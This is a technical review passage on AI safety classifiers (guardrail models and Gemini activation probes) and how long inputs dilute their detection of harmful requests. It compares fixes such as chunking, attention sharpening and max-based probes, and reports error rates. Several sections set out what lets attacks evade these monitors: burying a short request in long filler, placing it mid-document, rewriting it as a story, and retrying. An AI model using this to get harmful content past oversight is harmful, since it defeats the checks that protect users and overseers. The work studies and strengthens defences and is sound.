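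The experiment used three kinds of convolution. Lightweight convolutions share weights between groups of coordinates in the word vectors, dynamic ones compute their filter weights from the current word, and dilated ones leave gaps between the words they combine. All the models kept the attention layers that pass the encoded text to the output part, so the experiment compares ways of encoding text rather than ways of aggregating scores.

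The toxicity tasks used about 3.8 million training comments from the Civil Comments collection and 562,000 from Wikipedia. The table shows accuracy.

| Model | Civil Comments, no pretraining | Civil Comments, pretrained | Wikipedia, no pretraining | Wikipedia, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 77.2% | 81.2% | 91.9% | 91.5% |
| Lightweight convolution | 78.6% | 81.5% | 91.1% | 93.6% |
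| Dilated convolution | 79.9% | 81.7% | 92.3% | 93.8% |
| Dynamic convolution | 78.5% | 81.8% | 90.1% | 93.8% |

With pretraining, all three convolutional models beat the transformer on both collections, though by less than a percentage point on Civil Comments. Without pretraining, two of the three were less accurate than the transformer on the Wikipedia comments, although Tay and colleagues write that convolutions always did better on toxicity. They report one figure per model, from the best point in training, and no measure of variation between runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

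They also report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall for one class. The pretrained transformer's F1 on the Wikipedia comments is 95.1%. If this comes from the same point in training as its 91.5% accuracy, that class must make up at least 83% of the comments. It is presumably the harmless class, so these scores are a poor guide to how many toxic comments each model catches.

Tay and colleagues tested tasks with very different amounts of training data, but did not vary the number of labels within a task. On the four classification tasks with 4,500 to 120,000 training examples, pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy by 9 to 16 percentage points. On the three with more than 500,000, the change was between −0.5 and +4 points. This pattern is consistent with pretraining replacing some of the labels a classifier needs, but it is only suggestive because the tasks also differ in difficulty.

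Pretrained convolutions did better than the transformer on six of the seven classification tasks. They were also faster, and their speed advantage grew with input length, because the computation needed grows linearly with length for convolution and quadratically for self-attention.

Convolutions did much worse than the transformer on tasks that require comparing two texts. On MultiNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, they reached about 75% accuracy, against 84% for the transformer. On SQuAD, where the model finds the answer to a question in a passage, their F1 was about 70%, against 90% for the transformer. Tay and colleagues attribute the gap to the convolutions' lack of cross-attention, which connects words in one text directly to matching words in the other.

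Distance is probably only part of the problem. Twelve layers of seven-word filters can combine information from up to 36 words on either side, enough to connect many pairs of short sentences. But the filters combine words mainly by relative position, whereas attention can select a word by its content. Adding a single cross-attention layer raised the convolutional model's accuracy on MultiNLI to about 83%. Over 30,000 words, a mechanism like this would be essential, because seven-word filters would need thousands of layers to span the distance.

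## Guardrail models on long text

Most guardrail models are transformers fine-tuned on short prompts and answers. Such a model may recognise a harmful request when it appears alone but miss it in the middle of a long document. Chen and colleagues tested 13 guardrail models for this. They took labelled prompts and answers, some harmful and some harmless, from 17 public benchmarks and inserted them at five positions in Wikipedia text. To keep the Wikipedia text harmless, they ran several guardrails on every passage of it and dropped any passage that at least one guardrail flagged.

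On average, recall was 50 percentage points lower on the longest inputs (32,768 words) than on the shortest (256 words). The table shows seven of the paper's 15 rows. Two models have two rows each, one for a strict mode and one for a loose mode, which differ in how they treat borderline content.

| Guardrail model | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 4,096 words | Recall, 32,768 words | Harmless inputs passed, 256 words | Harmless inputs passed, 32,768 words | Unreadable outputs, 32,768 words |
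|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 83.8% | 56.9% | 39.7% |
| ShieldGemma | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0% | 95.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 92.1% | 98.3% | 0% |
| NemotronGuard V2 | 64.4% | 17.1% | 25.1% | 92.1% | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 84.8% | 95.3% | 0% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 67.2% | 77.8% | 0% |
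| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 81.1% | 79.9% | 6.5% |

The share of harmless inputs that the guardrails passed hardly changed on average. The paper's text gives a fall of 1.3 points, but its table averages to a rise of 1.3, so the minus sign is probably a mistake. Most models passed more harmless inputs as length increased, while others passed fewer. The increase is not an improvement for a model like ShieldGemma, which ends up passing everything, including harmful inputs.

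The four models that passed fewer harmless inputs were the ones that often failed to produce a readable verdict. Chen and colleagues count an unreadable output as an error on both harmful and harmless inputs. The misses behind WildGuard's 0.1% recall therefore include harmful inputs on which it gave no readable verdict. A service that blocked every input without a readable verdict would catch these, but would also block many harmless documents.

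Recall did not fall steadily in every model. NemotronGuard V2 had higher recall at 32,768 words than at 4,096, and recall in two other models recovered slightly between 16,384 and 32,768 words.

### Separating dilution from length

Adding filler lengthens an input and also dilutes the harmful passage, making it a smaller share of the text. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues built a second set of inputs without filler, repeating the harmful passage until it filled the whole input. From the shortest to the longest inputs, average recall fell from 85% to 68% without filler and from 76% to 25% with it. They conclude that dilution causes most of the loss.

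This control probably understates the effect of length, because a long input of this kind can contain hundreds of copies of the passage, at all positions, and the guardrail needs to recognise only one. Repetition seems to help even at 256 words, where recall was 9 points higher than with filler. A fairer test of length alone would use long documents that are harmful throughout but not repetitive.

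Chen and colleagues also grouped the inputs with filler by the harmful passage's share of the words. For prompts, recall was 74% when the passage made up at least half of the input and 32% when it made up less than 0.5%. The forty-word request in a 32,000-word document makes up about 0.1%. These figures do not separate the effect of dilution from that of length either, because the smallest shares occur in the longest inputs.

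The decline also occurs with filler other than Wikipedia text. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test on six of the models, recall fell between the shortest and longest inputs by 41 points with chat conversations, 35 with program code and 33 with Chinese text.

Filler on the same topic as the harmful passage gave slightly higher recall than random filler, by 1.7 to 4.5 points depending on length. This may be surprising, since related text should compete more strongly for attention. Chen and colleagues suggest that related filler keeps the model sensitive to risk. But they report only recall for this comparison, so related filler may instead make the guardrails more likely to flag any text, harmful or not.

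An independent test found a smaller effect of length. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) added harmless Wikipedia passages to 6,795 harmful queries, imitating a system that retrieves documents to answer questions. They tested three versions of Llama Guard and two general-purpose models with moderation instructions. Adding five passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average, and 72% of these changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. A single passage caused most of the changes, and adding up to ten caused few more. They therefore doubt that length is the main cause.

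However, their measure counts changes in both directions. With one added passage, about half of Llama Guard 3's changes were harmful queries that it newly missed and the other half were harmful queries that it newly caught, so the two nearly cancelled out. With ten passages, 75% of the changes were new misses. For Llama Guard 4, this share rose from 55% with one passage to 95% with ten. Additional passages therefore did more damage than the total number of changes suggests.

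The inputs also differed from those of Chen and colleagues. She and colleagues used ten passages of a little over 1,000 characters each, or fewer than 2,000 words in total. They combined the query and passages in a standard template, which presumably makes the query easier to find than a request buried in an article.

### Beginning, middle and end

Chen and colleagues tested five insertion points and found higher recall at the two ends than in the middle, so the guardrails were not exactly invariant to position. For prompts, the difference in recall grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 at 16,384 words. At 32,768 words it shrank, because recall at the end of the prompt dropped from 55% to 31%. For answers, the difference grew from almost nothing to 18 points, and recall was highest at the beginning at every length.

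Chen and colleagues attribute these patterns to the fixed text that surrounds a prompt or answer when a guardrail reads it. The guardrail may have learned to look for instructions next to this text. At 8,192 and 16,384 words, detection differed by 38 to 44 points between the ends and the middle of the text in three models, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and PolyGuard detected harmful passages fairly reliably at all positions.

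Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, found a different pattern in three general-purpose models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They mixed harmful and harmless sentences from social media and Wikipedia comments, numbered them, and asked the model to list the numbers of the harmful ones. In 1,500-token inputs that were one-quarter harmful, Llama 3 found harmful sentences most reliably in the first third and least reliably in the last. Adding harmless sentences while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed lowered both recall and precision, another case of dilution.

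Both studies found good recall for harmful text at the beginning of the input, but their results for the end differ, so the effect of placing it there may depend on the model and the task format. Developers who test a guardrail only with harmful text at the start would overestimate how much it catches elsewhere.

### What happens to attention

To find out how filler weakens detection, Chen and colleagues measured how much attention the last token before the verdict gives to the harmful passage in six of the guardrails, averaging over all layers and attention heads. From the shortest to the longest inputs, this attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. Over the same range, a fixed-length passage's share of the input falls by a factor of 128, so attention dilutes the passage much less than a plain mean would.

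They also measured the margin between the model's scores for "unsafe" and "safe", or their equivalents. A positive margin means the model judges the input harmful. On harmful inputs with filler, the average margin shrank in all six models, and in several models the margin fell below zero for many inputs. On inputs that repeated the harmful passage, the margin did not generally decline. Attention to the passage rose on these inputs, but this was almost inevitable because they contained hardly any other text.

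Across the six models and eight lengths, even after adjusting for length, the correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin and 0.83 between margin and recall. The correlation between margin and recall is unsurprising because the margin determines the verdict. The one between attention and margin is more informative, but the 48 data points come from only six models, and something else could affect both quantities. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove causation.

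Two interventions provide stronger evidence. The first hid all the filler from the model, which raised recall on inputs of 8,192 words or more from 47.8% to 70.2%. When the researchers instead left an equal amount of random filler visible and hid the harmful passage, recall fell to 24.0%. They take this to mean that recall improved because the harmful passage remained visible, not because the input became shorter. But the second condition shows only that the model needs to see the passage. Hiding the filler both removes the dilution and shortens the input, so this experiment cannot show which of the two caused the misses.

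In the second intervention, Chen and colleagues directly increased attention to the harmful passage. They selected the 5% of attention heads that most consistently attended more to the passage than to the filler. In these heads, they multiplied the attention from the last token to the passage by 2, 4 or 8, then rescaled the weights to add up to one. Recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, respectively. The same change in randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

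Attention in these heads therefore affects the verdict. But even the largest increase recovered only 6.4 points, while the six models had lost roughly 30 compared with short inputs. The intervention changed only the last token's attention, so some of the remaining loss may arise earlier, when the model computes the other tokens' vectors.

The heads that attended most to the harmful passage were largely the same in the guardrails as in the pretrained models they were fine-tuned from. On the longest inputs, the guardrails' top heads gave the passage 1.8 to 5.3 times as much attention as the pretrained models' top heads did. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism instead of building a new one. That would presumably take fewer labelled examples, but Chen and colleagues did not vary the number of examples.

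### The same classifier on every chunk

The simplest remedy is to cut the input into chunks of 64 to 512 words, run the guardrail on each chunk, and flag the input if the guardrail flags any chunk. Chen and colleagues call this chunked detection. With 256-word chunks, a 32,768-word document becomes 128 inputs. A forty-word request then makes up 16% of its chunk, compared with about 0.1% of the whole document.

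Chunking gives a transformer locality and weight sharing, the two properties that distinguish a CNN from an FCN. Each verdict depends on only one chunk, and the guardrail applies the same weights to every chunk. Flagging the input if any chunk is flagged is equivalent to taking the maximum of the verdicts, so reordering whole chunks does not change the result.

Chunking does not require retraining the guardrail. Developers already have labels for short texts, and chunking applies what the guardrail learned from them at every position in a long one. It also avoids the main difficulty of multiple-instance learning, because the training labels belong to short texts instead of whole documents. But Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune any guardrails on long documents, so their results do not show how many long labelled documents chunking replaces.

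Their alternative, attention-head sharpening, keeps the input whole. In the heads that favour harmful passages, it divides all attention scores by a temperature below 1 before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 squares the ratio between any two attention weights. Suppose each of the forty harmful words gets 10 times as much attention as each of the 31,960 others. The harmful words then receive 1.2% of the total attention. After sharpening, each gets 100 times as much as each other word, and their combined share rises to 11%. In a 256-word chunk containing all forty, their share would be 65% without sharpening. Unlike the intervention that multiplied attention to the harmful passage, sharpening does not require knowing where the passage is, and it applies to every token that attends to the text.

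The next table shows the average F1 score of the six guardrails for the harmful class. Each method uses the same setting at all lengths. Chunking uses 256-word chunks, and sharpening uses a temperature of 0.5 in 10% of the heads.

| Words in the input | Original guardrail | Chunked | Sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 80.7 | 80.9 | 83.1 |
| 1,024 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 80.4 |
| 4,096 | 59.8 | 79.4 | 74.2 |
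| 16,384 | 49.2 | 78.3 | 65.4 |
| 32,768 | 40.2 | 78.1 | 56.2 |

Chunking almost removes the decline with length. Sharpening performs slightly better up to about 1,000 words, but then its performance also declines, as expected, because it raises the harmful passage's share of attention without limiting the amount of filler.

Chen and colleagues propose choosing the setting separately for each guardrail, input length and type of text. Their system first runs the guardrail on the whole input and accepts an "unsafe" verdict. Otherwise it applies the chosen setting, which may be to do nothing. On harmful and harmless passages not used to choose settings, average F1 rose from 64.9 to 82.0 with chunking and to 76.4 with sharpening. Most of the gain from chunking didn't depend on choosing settings separately, since one setting for all inputs reached 80.4.

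Chunking helped little when a guardrail already performed well on long text. On the same test, it raised Llama Guard 3 from 50.0 to 77.4 but PolyGuard only from 80.8 to 82.8. On two sets of long answers, PolyGuard's F1 fell by 0.5 and 2.2 points, and Qwen3Guard-Gen's did not change. Averaged over all five benchmarks in the paper, PolyGuard's score fell by 0.1 points.

### Compute and false alarms

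The system with chunking processes 1.4 times as many tokens as the original guardrail on 256-word inputs and 2.9 times as many on the longest ones. It often processes the text twice, whole and in chunks, and presumably repeats the guardrail's instructions for every chunk. Sharpening takes 1.5 to 1.8 times as much computation as the original. Token counts somewhat overstate the computation chunking needs, because self-attention makes 128 times fewer comparisons between words when a 32,768-word input is split into 128 chunks. Chunking works with a guardrail available only as a commercial service, whereas sharpening requires access to the model's internals.

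The more serious drawback of chunking is false alarms. With 256-word chunks, the guardrails flagged 14% of harmless inputs of 256 words and 45% of those of 32,768 words. With 64-word chunks, they flagged 75% of the longest harmless inputs. If every chunk had an independent 14% chance of a false alarm, practically all the long inputs would trigger one. The actual rate was probably lower because Chen and colleagues had screened the filler with guardrails beforehand. Chunking could therefore raise more false alarms on real documents, which are unscreened. It could also raise fewer, because some of the harmless passages came from benchmarks designed to provoke false alarms, and ordinary documents would contain such passages less often.

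The rise in false positives looks small in the F1 scores because 58% of the benchmark's inputs are harmful. The averages for the system with chunking imply that recall rose from roughly 54% to 84%, while the false positive rate rose from 17% to 29%. If only 1% of inputs were harmful, about 3% of flags would be correct with or without chunking. The same would be true of sharpening, which has a recall of roughly 71% and a false positive rate of 22%. The comparison does not hold the false positive rate constant, so part of the higher recall may come from flagging more inputs of every kind. Lowering the original guardrail's cut-off would have a similar effect, and it is unclear how much recall that would recover.

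Ghorbanpour and Fraser observed the same trade-off when they gave their models one sentence at a time, in effect a very small chunk. Llama 3 caught 98% of toxic comments this way, but only 28% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it flagged about 30% of the harmless comments. At that rate, a rule that flags a document if any sentence looks toxic would flag almost every document made up of 20 harmless comments.

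When the models saw many sentences together instead of one at a time, recall was lower, but the share of sentences they flagged was much closer to the true share of harmful ones. Precision could also be higher in inputs of up to 1,500 tokens. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that the surrounding sentences help a model judge how many are harmful, even if it flags some of the wrong ones.

### Harm that depends on distant passages

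Cutting a text into chunks can split a harmful passage. A forty-word request crosses a boundary in 15% of possible alignments with 256-word chunks, and in 61% with 64-word chunks. Overlapping windows reduce this problem. The guardrail in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses windows that can overlap by half, and it flags the input if it classifies any window as unsafe. When 1,024-token windows start every 512 tokens, every passage of up to 512 tokens fits completely into at least one window, but the guardrail processes most of the text twice. Starting windows less often takes less compute but leaves less overlap.

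Overlap does not help when the relevant passages are far apart, such as the name of a hospital's network on page 3 and the request for a login script on page 50. *Examining the Effectiveness of Transformer-Based Smart Contract Vulnerability Scan* (2026) raises the same concern about program code, where the features that make up a vulnerability can be scattered across chunks. Its 2,048-token windows overlap by a quarter, which keeps nearby features together but not distant ones.

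Chunking can also cause a false alarm on a harmless news report by separating an extortionist's demand from the words that mark it as a quotation. Larger chunks make both problems less frequent, but they can dilute the signal from a short harmful passage more.

The benchmark by Chen and colleagues cannot measure these losses, because each inserted passage keeps the label it had on its own, regardless of the filler around it. The comparison therefore favours chunking. Their system first judges the whole input, which gives the guardrail a chance to connect distant passages, although dilution affects this verdict. This first check does not prevent false alarms on quotations, because the system flags the input if a chunk looks harmful, even when it judged the whole input "safe".

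One alternative is to summarise a long input and classify the summary, but *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that a summary can leave out details that matter for safety. Zhang and Wan (2026), in *RST-Guarder*, keep the separate verdicts but combine them differently. A parser first identifies how the segments of a text relate in meaning, and the method then uses these relations to combine the guardrail's segment scores step by step into one score. The guardrail needs no additional training, and Zhang and Wan report better detection on long texts and significantly fewer false positives across several guardrails and benchmarks.

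Such relations could in principle show that a demand is part of a quotation. The hospital example is harder because the guardrail would probably give both passages low scores. A rule that combines only scores and relations cannot detect that one passage names the target for the other.

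## Activation probes for cyber misuse in Gemini

An activation probe uses far less compute than a separate guardrail model, but it still has to combine thousands of token scores into one, so the same dilution can occur. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this problem with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. Every probe in the study reads the same layer, halfway through the model, so differences between probes come largely from how they transform each token's activations and how they aggregate the results.

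### Short training inputs, very long test inputs

The training set had 3,175 inputs, made up of 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several conversation turns. Kramár and colleagues also describe training on harmless questions about security, but the count has no separate entry for these. Harmful inputs make up 62% of the training set, so positives were rare only in that each attack is a small part of a long test input.

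The short attacks have fewer than 10,000 tokens. To make long test inputs, the researchers placed short requests before, after or between blocks of code from related software projects. The long harmless inputs were ordinary coding requests padded in the same way, and they averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A forty-word request would make up less than 0.01% of an input that long.

The researchers excluded long attacks built from requests that were also in the training data. Nearly all the published rates for long inputs equal a whole number divided by 231 for attacks or by 812 for harmless inputs, so the test sets presumably contained 231 attacks and 812 harmless inputs.

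Each probe's cut-off minimizes the weighted error on a validation set without long inputs. The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. False alarms on ordinary traffic have the highest weight because attacks are rare.

### Five ways to score the tokens

Let x(j) be the activation vector at token j, and let y(j) be the output of a small two-layer network that takes x(j) as input. The vectors w, v and q are learned. For an input of n tokens, the probes compute the following scores:

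- mean: S = [w·x(1) + … + w·x(n)] / n
- exponential moving average: S = the largest of E(1), …, E(n), with E(0) = 0 and E(j) = 0.5·w·x(j) + 0.5·E(j − 1)
- attention: S = the attention-weighted mean of v·y(1), …, v·y(n), with weights proportional to exp(q·y(j))
- MultiMax: S = the largest of v·y(1), …, v·y(n)
- rolling-window attention: S = the highest result of the attention formula over all runs of ten consecutive tokens, with weights that add up to one within each run

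The last three formulas are for a single head, but the actual probes add up the results of 10 or 20 heads, each with its own learned vectors. The moving-average probe is trained as a mean probe and differs only in how it scores new inputs. Rolling-window attention adds attention weights to an earlier probe that took the highest unweighted average over all windows.

Suppose six tokens have scores of 0, 0, 6, 6, 0 and 0, q·y is 2 at the two high-scoring tokens and 0 elsewhere, and the rolling window covers three tokens instead of ten. The moving average is then 0, 0, 3, 4.5, 2.25 and 1.125, so its maximum is 4.5. Attention gives each high-scoring token e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of each other token, so the two together get 79% of the weight and the score is 4.7. The table also shows the results when harmless tokens with a score of 0 extend the input to a million tokens, and when only one of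 the six tokens has a high score.

| Probe | Two high tokens among six | Two high tokens among a million | One high token among six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 0.00001 | 1.0 |
| Moving average | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Attention | 4.7 | 0.00009 | 3.6 |
| MultiMax | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Rolling-window attention | 5.6 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

Padding drives the scores of the mean and attention probes almost to zero and leaves the other three unchanged. MultiMax gives an isolated spike the same score as a longer stretch, whereas the moving average and the rolling window give the spike a lower score. This difference matters because harmless code can contain isolated words that look suspicious.

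All five probes can run while the model reads the text. For attention-based probes, Kramár and colleagues derive an update that needs only two stored numbers per head. Each new token changes the running score A to A + β·(v·y − A), where β is that token's share of all the attention so far. The computation therefore grows linearly with the length of the input.

### Missed attacks and false alarms on long inputs

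The next table shows results on long inputs at two cut-offs. The stricter cut-off comes from an appendix where missed attacks have a weight of 1 instead of 5. In two rows, the probe was trained with attention weights but scored new inputs with the MultiMax formula.

| Probe | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs flagged | Attacks missed, stricter | Harmless inputs flagged, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
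| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.7% | 13.5% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| Attention, scored by maximum | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.2% | 3.8% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Rolling-window attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| Rolling-window attention, scored by maximum | 1.7% | 1.8% | 4.8% | 0.5% |

Two comparisons best isolate the effect of aggregation, because the probes in each had the same kind of training. Replacing the mean with the maximum of a moving average reduced missed attacks from 99.1% to 1.7% but raised false alarms from 0.5% to 13.5%. Replacing attention weights with a maximum reduced missed attacks from 87.9% to zero but raised false alarms from zero to 44.0%.

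The mean and attention probes' misses are consistent with Barnfield and colleagues' model, which predicts dilution when a query that works on short inputs is applied to long ones. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe flagged none of the 812 long harmless inputs. This contradicts their stated reason for developing MultiMax, which is that attention flags too many long inputs.

Taking a maximum over tokens avoids dilution, but each additional token can cause a false alarm. The long harmless inputs are built from requests in the short test set, so the two sets are directly comparable. The MultiMax probe flagged 0.3% of the short harmless inputs and 7.8% of the long ones. If false alarms were independent, a long input would have nearly 30 times as many chances to cause one. The ratio is also about 30 for the attention probe scored by a maximum, but less than 2 for rolling-window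 attention, where averaging over ten tokens probably removes many isolated spikes.

Training also affects how high those spikes are. In an attention probe, a harmless token can have a very high value v·y without affecting the score if its attention weight is low. Training therefore does little to lower that value. MultiMax scoring ignores the attention weights, so such a token can determine the result. Training with the maximum lowers a probe's highest scores on harmless inputs, which may explain why a probe trained this way flagged 7.8% of long harmless inputs instead of 44.0%.

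Part of the 44.0% comes from a badly placed cut-off. With the stricter one, false alarms fall to 3.8% and missed attacks rise only to 2.2%, though this may not be exactly the same probe, because the researchers also chose the random start again under the new weights. A stricter cut-off does not help the mean or attention probes, because they score harmful inputs too low. A much looser one might help, but the paper does not report how well these probes do on long inputs at other cut-offs.

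Cut-offs can also fail to transfer between datasets for reasons unrelated to length. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports this problem for probes that detect harmful requests. On a separate set of prompts, they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

### Aggregation in place of long training inputs

An attention probe can also learn to handle long inputs by training on them. When Kramár and colleagues added long inputs to the training data, the probe missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless inputs. Rolling-window attention did nearly as well when trained only on short inputs, missing 3.0% and flagging 1.2%, so the inductive bias of its aggregation rule substituted for long training data.

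Training on long inputs raised the cost of training 22-fold. The researchers store activations once and reuse them to train many probes. Activations from a short input take up little space, but a million-token input produces a million activation vectors. The full set does not fit in the processors' memory, so the training program has to keep moving data in and out. The team wrote a loading system that used the processors about five times more efficiently, but the cost was still high. It would have been even higher for the automated search described below, which trained thousands of probes.

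The inductive bias mainly reduced computation. It is unclear whether it also reduced the number of labeled examples needed, because developers can make long training inputs by adding harmless code to short requests that already have labels. Kramár and colleagues made their long test inputs this way.

A probe that generalises well to longer inputs does not necessarily need fewer labelled examples, and the study did not vary the number of examples. On short attacks, where length played no role, rolling-window attention missed 8.6% and plain attention missed 10.0%, so they learned about equally well from the same data. The study therefore shows how a bias affects performance on longer inputs, whereas the theorems by Lahoti and colleagues concern how many examples a network needs when training and test inputs have the same length.

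### Overall error and the role of chance

Kramár and colleagues combine nine error rates into one overall figure. The test covers long inputs, short attacks, multi-turn conversations, known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safety measures) and attacks rewritten by a language model. The paper's formula gives missed attacks a weight of 5, but the reported figures match a weight of 2. The next table gives the reported figures alongside figures calculated from the published error rates with a weight of 5. The Gemini models in the table are given written instructions to act as guardrails.

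| Classifier | Overall error, as reported | With a weight of 5 for missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 4.2% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 2.38% | 3.9% |
| Rolling-window attention, scored by maximum | 2.50% | 3.6% |
| Architecture from automated search | 2.53% | 4.2% |
| Rolling-window attention | 2.64% | 4.3% |
| Attention | 3.53% | 7.3% |
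| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 6.7% |
| MultiMax | 5.35% | 7.0% |
| Linear, mean | 6.18% | 12.3% |
| Linear, moving average | 8.63% | 8.5% |
| Attention, scored by maximum | 21.93% | 19.7% |

The overall error can hide an almost complete failure on one kind of attack. In the reported figures, plain attention has a lower overall error than MultiMax even though it misses 88% of long attacks. Those misses add only 1.5 percentage points to its overall error, while MultiMax's false alarms on 7.8% of long harmless inputs add 3.4 points. With a weight of 5, MultiMax has a slightly lower error.

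According to the paper's text, the rolling-window attention probe scored by a maximum outperforms all the language models, but in the table it beats only Flash Lite. The ranking again depends on the weights. With the appendix's weight of 1 for missed attacks, the probe has an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The probes also cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models.

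The random starting weights could affect these comparisons. The researchers trained each kind of probe from 100 random starts and kept the one with the lowest validation error. Compared with the median start, this lowered the test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points (median 0.3). The choice of architecture mattered more. At the median start, the error was 6.4% for the linear mean and 2.5% for the best architecture (2.7% in the appendix).

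For most architectures, some of the other starts did much better on the test than the chosen one. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might help identify these better starts. Adding some long inputs would be an obvious first step, since running a trained probe on them takes far less compute than training on them.

To test whether lucky starts could explain the differences between architectures, the researchers repeatedly resampled the 100 starts and selected the best one each time. Rolling-window attention beat both linear probes in every resample, plain attention in more than 99.6% and MultiMax in more than 99.9%. But it beat the architecture from the automated search in only 51% of resamples, so the data do not show which of the two is better.

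This procedure does not account for the limited number of test inputs. Rolling-window attention missed 7 of the 231 long attacks (3.0%), and the automated search's probe missed 11 (4.8%). That difference of four attacks could easily be due to chance, unlike the much larger gap between rolling-window attention and plain attention, which missed 203.

### An architecture found by automated search

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 architectures. Early in the search it rediscovered MultiMax, with a learned weight added for each head. The final probe computes several gated values for each token, takes the maximum and minimum of each across the input, and combines these in a weighted sum.

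AlphaEvolve's search arrived at taking a maximum by itself, which is some evidence that this form of aggregation suits the task. But according to an appendix, the score it tried to improve included missed attacks and false alarms on long inputs. So although the final probe's weights were trained only on short inputs, its architecture was chosen partly for its performance on long ones.

The search appeared to cut the attention probe's error by about half, but in the final comparison the error fell only from 3.53% to 2.53%. The researchers think some of the early progress came from random initializations that happened to score well on the chosen error measure.

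### When training and test inputs are alike

The advantage of the new architectures disappears when the test inputs resemble the training inputs. In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues tested the probes on public datasets about topics such as ethics, truthfulness and news categories, using activations from the open model Gemma 2. The median AUC was 98.3% for both plain attention and the architecture from the automated search, and 97.9% for both MultiMax and rolling-window attention. Logistic regression, a linear method, reached 95.1%.

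In these datasets, the evidence is often spread over the whole text, and the texts contain no long harmless padding. Taking the maximum discards the evidence outside the highest-scoring token or window, which is a disadvantage if many tokens contribute, as in Barnfield and colleagues' model.

The appendix also suggests that the main study's linear probes could have been better. The linear probe trained with the study's own setup had an AUC of 81.5%, compared with 95.1% for logistic regression. The researchers attribute the gap to training settings tuned for larger probes. However, weak training is unlikely to explain why the linear mean probe failed on long inputs, since it missed only 13.7% of short attacks.

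### A probe followed by a language model

The probe takes less compute than a language model, so a cascade uses the probe for clear cases and the language model for the rest. The system allows inputs that score below a lower cut-off on the probe, flags those that score above an upper one, and sends those in between to the language model.

Kramár and colleagues choose the cut-offs by first sending every input to the language model, then moving inputs to the probe, starting with those that have the lowest and highest scores. At each step, they move inputs from whichever end of the score range adds the least error per language-model call avoided. The added error can be negative, because the probe is sometimes right when the language model is wrong.

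The cascade of rolling-window attention and Gemini 2.5 Flash had its lowest error when it sent about 8% of inputs to Flash. This error was lower than either classifier's alone, and even a cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash had a lower error than Flash. However, the confidence intervals are wide and mostly overlap. The researchers also chose the best cut-offs using the test data, which makes the result slightly optimistic.

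Sending more inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash beyond the best point raised the error again, so the two classifiers must make partly different mistakes. Flash worked better as the second stage than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level.

In a cascade, the second-stage language model can correct the probe's mistakes only on inputs that reach it. If the probe dilutes the signal from a long attack so much that the score falls below the lower cut-off, the attack never reaches the language model. The probe's aggregation rule therefore matters even when the language model is strong.

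### Attackers who rewrite their requests

None of the aggregation rules solves the problem of attackers changing their wording. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each short attack as part of a story. Rolling-window attention missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks, compared with 8.6% of the originals. Flash missed 20.7% of the rewritten attacks and Pro missed 33.9%. Most classifiers did better on known jailbreak techniques, but all missed some of these attacks. The linear mean probe did worse, missing 70.5% of them, compared with 47.6% of the rewritten attacks.

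The researchers counted a rewritten attack as successful only if it avoided detection and also drew a harmful response from the model. Using AlphaEvolve to improve the rewriting instructions raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%. Giving the attacker feedback over several rounds worked no better than repeating the first attempt. But repetition alone is a serious threat, because ten attempts would succeed at least once 95% of the time if each had an independent 26% chance. The true figure would be lower because some requests are much harder to disguise than others.

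Attacks that develop over several turns are also difficult. Rolling-window attention missed 26.3% of them, and Flash missed 13.5%. A ten-token window cannot combine separate turns by itself, so it depends on the language model's activations to carry information from earlier turns. The training data also included only 41 such attacks.

### Later tests of the same probes

The most direct later test of rolling-window attention gave mixed results. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other probes on three open models, mostly for requests about biological and chemical weapons. Its performance measure is a version of the AUC that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives more weight to lower rates. Random guessing scores about 2% on this measure.

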